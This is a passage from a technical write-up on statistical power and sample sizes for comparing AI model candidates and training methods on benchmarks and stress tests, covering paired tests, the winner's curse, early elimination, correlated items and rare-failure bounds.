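If two candidates disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 15,700 items and a 3-point difference about 1,700. If the candidates were tested on separate items, their variances of 0.16 each would add to 0.32, which would replace d − δ² in the formula. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take 25,100 items per candidate.

A team that compares one candidate with each of the other 49 needs a stricter test. Under a Bonferroni correction, each comparison uses a significance level of 0.05/49, or about 0.1%. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.28 standard errors and the multiplier from 7.85 to 17.0, so the team needs more than twice as many items.

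| True difference | Shared items | Shared items, 49 comparisons | Separate items, per candidate | Separate items, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,700 | 34,000 | 25,100 | 54,500 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,800 | 2,800 | 6,100 |

The 80% power applies to each comparison separately. The chance of detecting all 49 differences is lower.

The team has to measure the disagreement rate, because the two accuracies only set limits on it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets the lower limit for medical tests at the difference between the two accuracies, and the upper limit at the rate expected from unrelated mistakes. For two candidates near 80% accuracy that are 1 point apart, the limits are about 1% and 32%, so the required number of items could be from 780 to 25,100.

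Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the paired formula to public leaderboards. In 40 comparisons between language models, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. The ratio is lower in the worked case, at 1.6, because the candidates' mistakes overlap less than those of the leaderboard models.

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives half the correct number of items. Some popular sample-size calculators return a figure for one group, and a user may multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. This leaves out the noise from the second model. In the worked case, ρ is 0.375 and the shortcut gives about 7,850 items instead of 15,700.

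The number of items needed also depends on the statistical test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the ordinary and "mid-p" versions of the test need almost the same number of pairs, while the exact conditional version needs considerably more. Kotawala gives a borderline example where two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The ordinary test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

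### What a small test can miss

With 500 items, the worked case has 80% power only for differences of 5.6 points or more. If the true difference is 1 point, the result is significant about 8% of the time. Significance then requires an observed gap of at least 3.9 points, about four times the true gap. About one in eleven of these significant results would favour the worse candidate.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers an even smaller test, with 60 tasks. For an exact significance test at the 5% level, the two systems must differ on at least six tasks, even if every difference favors the same system, so an observed improvement of less than 10 percentage points cannot be significant. A change that fixed 5% of tasks on average and broke none would reach significance only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

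Finding "no significant difference" between two seeds on 500 items is therefore weak evidence that they are equal. But the team may not need to know whether they are, because in the worked case, choosing the second-best candidate instead of the best lowers the true score by only 0.4 points on average.

### Reaching a target reliability

A team that wants a good choice from the whole group can aim for a reliability instead. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* uses a similar coefficient, the ratio of substantial variance to total variance. Each candidate's own error has a variance of about d/2 per item, so solving the reliability formula for n gives

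n = (d/2) / true spread² × R / (1 − R),

where R is the target and the spread is a proportion (0.01 for 1 point). In the worked case, the first factor is 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000. A reliability of 0.5 therefore takes 1,000 items, 0.8 takes 4,000 and 0.9 takes 9,000.

At 0.8, the winner's true score averages 2.0 points above the group and 0.24 points below the best candidate, and its measured score is inflated by 0.5 points on average. Increasing the test to 9,000 items would raise the winner's average true score by only about 0.1 points, so 0.8 is a reasonable place to stop.

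The number of items needed depends heavily on the true spread between candidates. If disagreement stays at 20%, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 1,000 items at a spread of 2 points and 16,000 at 0.5 points. At the 0.257 points that Jordan estimated for ImageNet-Sketch, it would take about 61,000. At that spread, even a perfect choice among 50 candidates would gain only 0.6 points, which may not justify the work.

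A team can estimate how many items it needs from a pilot test, because the ratio R/(1 − R), where R is the reliability, grows in direct proportion to the number of items. If a pilot of 500 items has a reliability of 1/3, its ratio is 0.5. A reliability of 0.8 requires a ratio of 4, so the team needs eight times as many items, or 4,000. This figure is only rough. If the pilot's estimate of the true variance were one standard error too high or too low (1.6 or 0.4 instead of 1), the calculation would give 2,500 or 10,000 items.

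### Keeping inflation below a tolerance

Xu and colleagues give a rule for teams that mainly want an accurate winning score. When the leading candidates are equally good, average inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so

items needed = current items × (current inflation / tolerated inflation)².

One bootstrap estimate puts the winner's-curse inflation on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks at 1.12 points. Based on that estimate, keeping the inflation below 1 point would take 631 tasks, below 0.5 points 2,522, and below 0.1 points 63,035. These figures depend heavily on the starting estimate. The same analysis reports 0.90 points for the two tied leaders, and with that figure the 1-point target would take only about 400 tasks, fewer than the benchmark already has.

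The rule is too cautious when candidates truly differ, because inflation then falls faster as the stress set grows. The table compares 50 equally good candidates with the worked case.

| Tolerated average inflation | Equal candidates | True spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,100 items | 1,800 items |
| 0.5 points | 20,200 items | 4,000 items |
| 0.25 points | 80,900 items | 8,500 items |

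Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items for equal candidates but only about doubles it in the worked case.

### Choosing a candidate close to the best

The statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed another aim in 1954. The team chooses a difference Δ that is too small to matter, called the *indifference zone*, and a probability such as 95%. It then uses enough items to select the best candidate with at least that probability whenever that candidate leads the others by at least Δ.

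The same number of items also protects the team when several candidates are close together. The winner's true score can fall short of the best candidate's only by as much as its luck exceeds the best candidate's luck. If no candidate is luckier than the best one by more than Δ, the winner must therefore be within Δ of the best. Under the normal model, this happens with 95% probability when

n = h² × (d/2) / Δ²,

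where h is the value that makes ∫ φ(x) Φ(x + h)^(K−1) dx equal to 0.95. For 50 candidates, h is about 4.07. The team needs 16,600 items for a Δ of 1 point, 4,100 for 2 points and 1,800 for 3 points. With only ten candidates, h falls to 3.42 and the 1-point figure to 11,700.

These numbers are high because the guarantee covers every possible arrangement of true scores, including the hardest, in which one candidate is exactly Δ above 49 equal ones. In the worked case, the candidates are more spread out, and the winner's average shortfall is already well below 1 point with 4,000 items.

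### Dropping weak candidates early

Scoring 50 candidates on 4,000 items takes 200,000 model runs. A team can reduce this by testing weak candidates on fewer items. In *racing*, the team checks the scores after each batch and drops any candidate that is clearly behind the leader. In *successive halving*, the team drops the lower-scoring half after each round and doubles the number of new items for the rest, so every round takes about the same number of runs.

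Racing saves little when candidates are nearly equal. With the margins from multiple comparisons with the best, about 42 of the 50 would remain after 500 items. Repeated checks also require wider margins, because each one could eliminate a good candidate by chance. In Kotawala's leaderboard comparisons, a test that remains valid at any stopping point roughly doubled the threshold.

Successive halving removes a fixed share of the candidates each round, whether or not the evidence is clear. A team with 25,000 runs could score 50 candidates on 100 items, 25 on another 200, 12 on about 400 more, and so on. A simpler version uses two rounds. The team scores all 50 on 250 items, then scores the top ten on 1,250 more and picks the one with the highest score over all 1,500. The table gives this version's average results under the normal model, in percentage points.

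| Plan | Model runs | Different items | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 on 500 items | 25,000 | 500 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| All 50 on 250, then the top ten on 1,250 more | 25,000 | 1,500 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All 50 on 1,500 items | 75,000 | 1,500 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

For the same number of runs, the two-round plan finds a better candidate and gives a more accurate score, but it needs three times as many different items. If the team has only 500 items and can run every candidate on all of them, early elimination has no benefit.

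Early elimination also biases the final score. After the first round, the top ten lead the group by 3.1 points on average, but only 0.6 points of that lead are real. Those lucky first-round results remain in the 1,500-item total. Leaving them out would not remove all the bias, because the second-round items also helped choose the winner. An unbiased score still requires a confirmation set.

### Related items and repeated answers

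All these figures assume independent items. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, note that correlated errors make a test behave like a smaller one. If a stress set contains m versions of each template, its *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between two versions of the same template. For a comparison of two candidates, r should measure the correlation in the *difference* between their results, because shared difficulty cancels out.

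With 50 templates of ten versions each, as in the earlier example, and an r of 0.2, the 500 items are equivalent to 179 independent ones. Writing more versions of each template could not raise this effective number above 50/0.2, or 250, so new templates would be more useful.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, includes this adjustment in its power calculations. Kotawala applied a similar one to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the analysis treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. Allowing for related questions within a subject raised the number to six.

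Xu and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified are not evidence that related tasks make ranking easier, although they appear to be. When they let tasks from the same code repository vary together, the leading group shrank from 13 systems to 4. But their ordinary calculation drew only 268 of the 500 tasks, which adds noise, while the grouped calculation used the noise level of the full benchmark.

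Asking a language model the same question several times also adds less precision than asking new questions. Suppose half of the variance in the difference between two candidates comes from which questions are in the test, and half from random variation in their answers. Sampling ten answers to each of 500 questions reduces only the variance from the answers, so the 5,000 answers give about the same precision as 900 questions with one answer each. Even unlimited sampling of the 500 questions would give no more precision than 1,000 questions with one answer each.

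### Rare failures

Some stress tests are designed to detect failures that should be very rare, such as a harmful answer to a particular kind of request. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. By this *rule of three*, no failures in 500 items shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 items without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000.

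A clean result is even weaker evidence when the team has picked it from the results of many candidates. If 50 candidates each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, each has a 61% chance of no failures on 500 items, so about 30 will tie with perfect scores. A Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 6.9/n, or 1.4% for 500 items. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the team would need 6,900 items with no failures if it used those items to choose the winner, but only 3,000 if it tested the chosen winner on fresh items.

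Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more items. Suppose one candidate fails on 0.1% of items and another on 0.2%, and they never fail on the same item. The paired formula gives about 23,500 items for this case. A team can find failures faster by testing mainly the inputs most likely to cause them, but the measured failure rate then no longer describes ordinary use.

### How large are real stress sets?

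Many real test sets are far too small to separate near-equal seeds. The table applies the paired formula to several stress tests and general benchmarks. To make them comparable, it assumes 20% disagreement, independent items, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Test set | Items | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 16.5 points |
| PolyRoute, twelve languages | 322 | 6.9 points |
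| Skin photographs, type II | 437 | 5.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.6 points |
| WildBench | 988 | 4.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.1 points |
| Pixelated ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 0.6 points |

Only the pixelated photographs could reliably reveal a 1-point difference. Software can make such a set by altering existing photographs, but people have to write or check the items for many other stress tests.

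Disagreement can be much lower than 20%. The top five systems in *PolyRoute* (2026) disagree on only 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter 1% significance level, the paper calculates a detectable difference of 3.6 points, which is larger than the biggest gap among those systems, 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items, too few for the paper to rank systems by language.

Fairness tests can be even smaller. *Qistas* increased its set of paired requests for testing refusals from 30 to 50 because 30 pairs could detect only extreme bias. Even 50 pairs can reliably detect a threefold difference in refusal rates between the two sides only if the model treats the sides differently in 60% of the pairs.

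*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a larger test of hidden biases in language models, used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each possible bias. It reports that 1,000 to 2,000 pairs can detect a difference of roughly 4 to 5 points after correcting for multiple comparisons, assuming 20% disagreement. The formula above gives 4.1 to 5.8 points. A set of this size could find a seed with a serious problem but could not reliably rank the candidates in the worked case.

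### One trained model or a training method?

These calculations apply to finished models. Showing that one training *method* is better than another also requires several training runs, because a single run may be better or worse than the method's average.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra simulated this problem for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025). They extended an existing model of false claims by adding variation between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for each method. In this model, a claim is doubtful if there is at least a 5% chance that the reported order of two methods is wrong. With the added variation, a convincing claim required a difference of more than 3 points, and a 1-point difference remained doubtful however large the test set was.

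More test items cannot solve this, because with one run per method, seed variation alone gives the difference between methods a standard error of √2, or 1.4 points. Even on an unlimited test set, a 1-point lead would have a 24% chance of favoring the worse method, and the lead would have to be 2.3 points to reduce that chance to 5%.

The 1-point figure may be too high for large test sets. It comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds could come from sampling noise. The simulation adds the sampling noise of a finite test set separately, so it may count some of that noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated false claims on large test sets. With Jordan's true spread of 0.257 points for ImageNet-Sketch, the minimum convincing lead on an unlimited test set would fall from 2.3 points to 0.6.

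Bouthillier and colleagues state that when a user receives finished models, for example through a paid service or a competition, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. A team choosing among 50 finished models trained from different seeds is in this position. It can show that its winner beats the incumbent without retraining either model, though it must still account for having picked the winner as the best of 50.

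To compare methods, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many arbitrary choices as possible, including the seed and how the data is divided. In their five case studies, the choice of data caused the most variation, and the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. They propose estimating how often a run of method A beats a run of method B. To count as better, A should win significantly more than half the time, and the confidence interval for its win rate should extend above 75%. If scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a 75% win rate means the methods' average scores differ by about one standard deviation.

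They simulated this rule and two common alternatives:

| Rule | False claims of improvement | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Estimate how often A beats B | about 5% | about 30% |

The rule for averages missed so many improvements because its threshold was too high. The threshold matched the size of typical published gains and did not shrink as the number of runs grew.

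In the worked case, detecting a 1-point difference between two methods' averages would take about 16 runs of each, even with unlimited stress items. The team must also select runs the same way for both methods. If it compared the best of 50 new runs with a single run of the old method on the same 500 items, the new method would appear 3.9 points better on average even if the two methods were identical.
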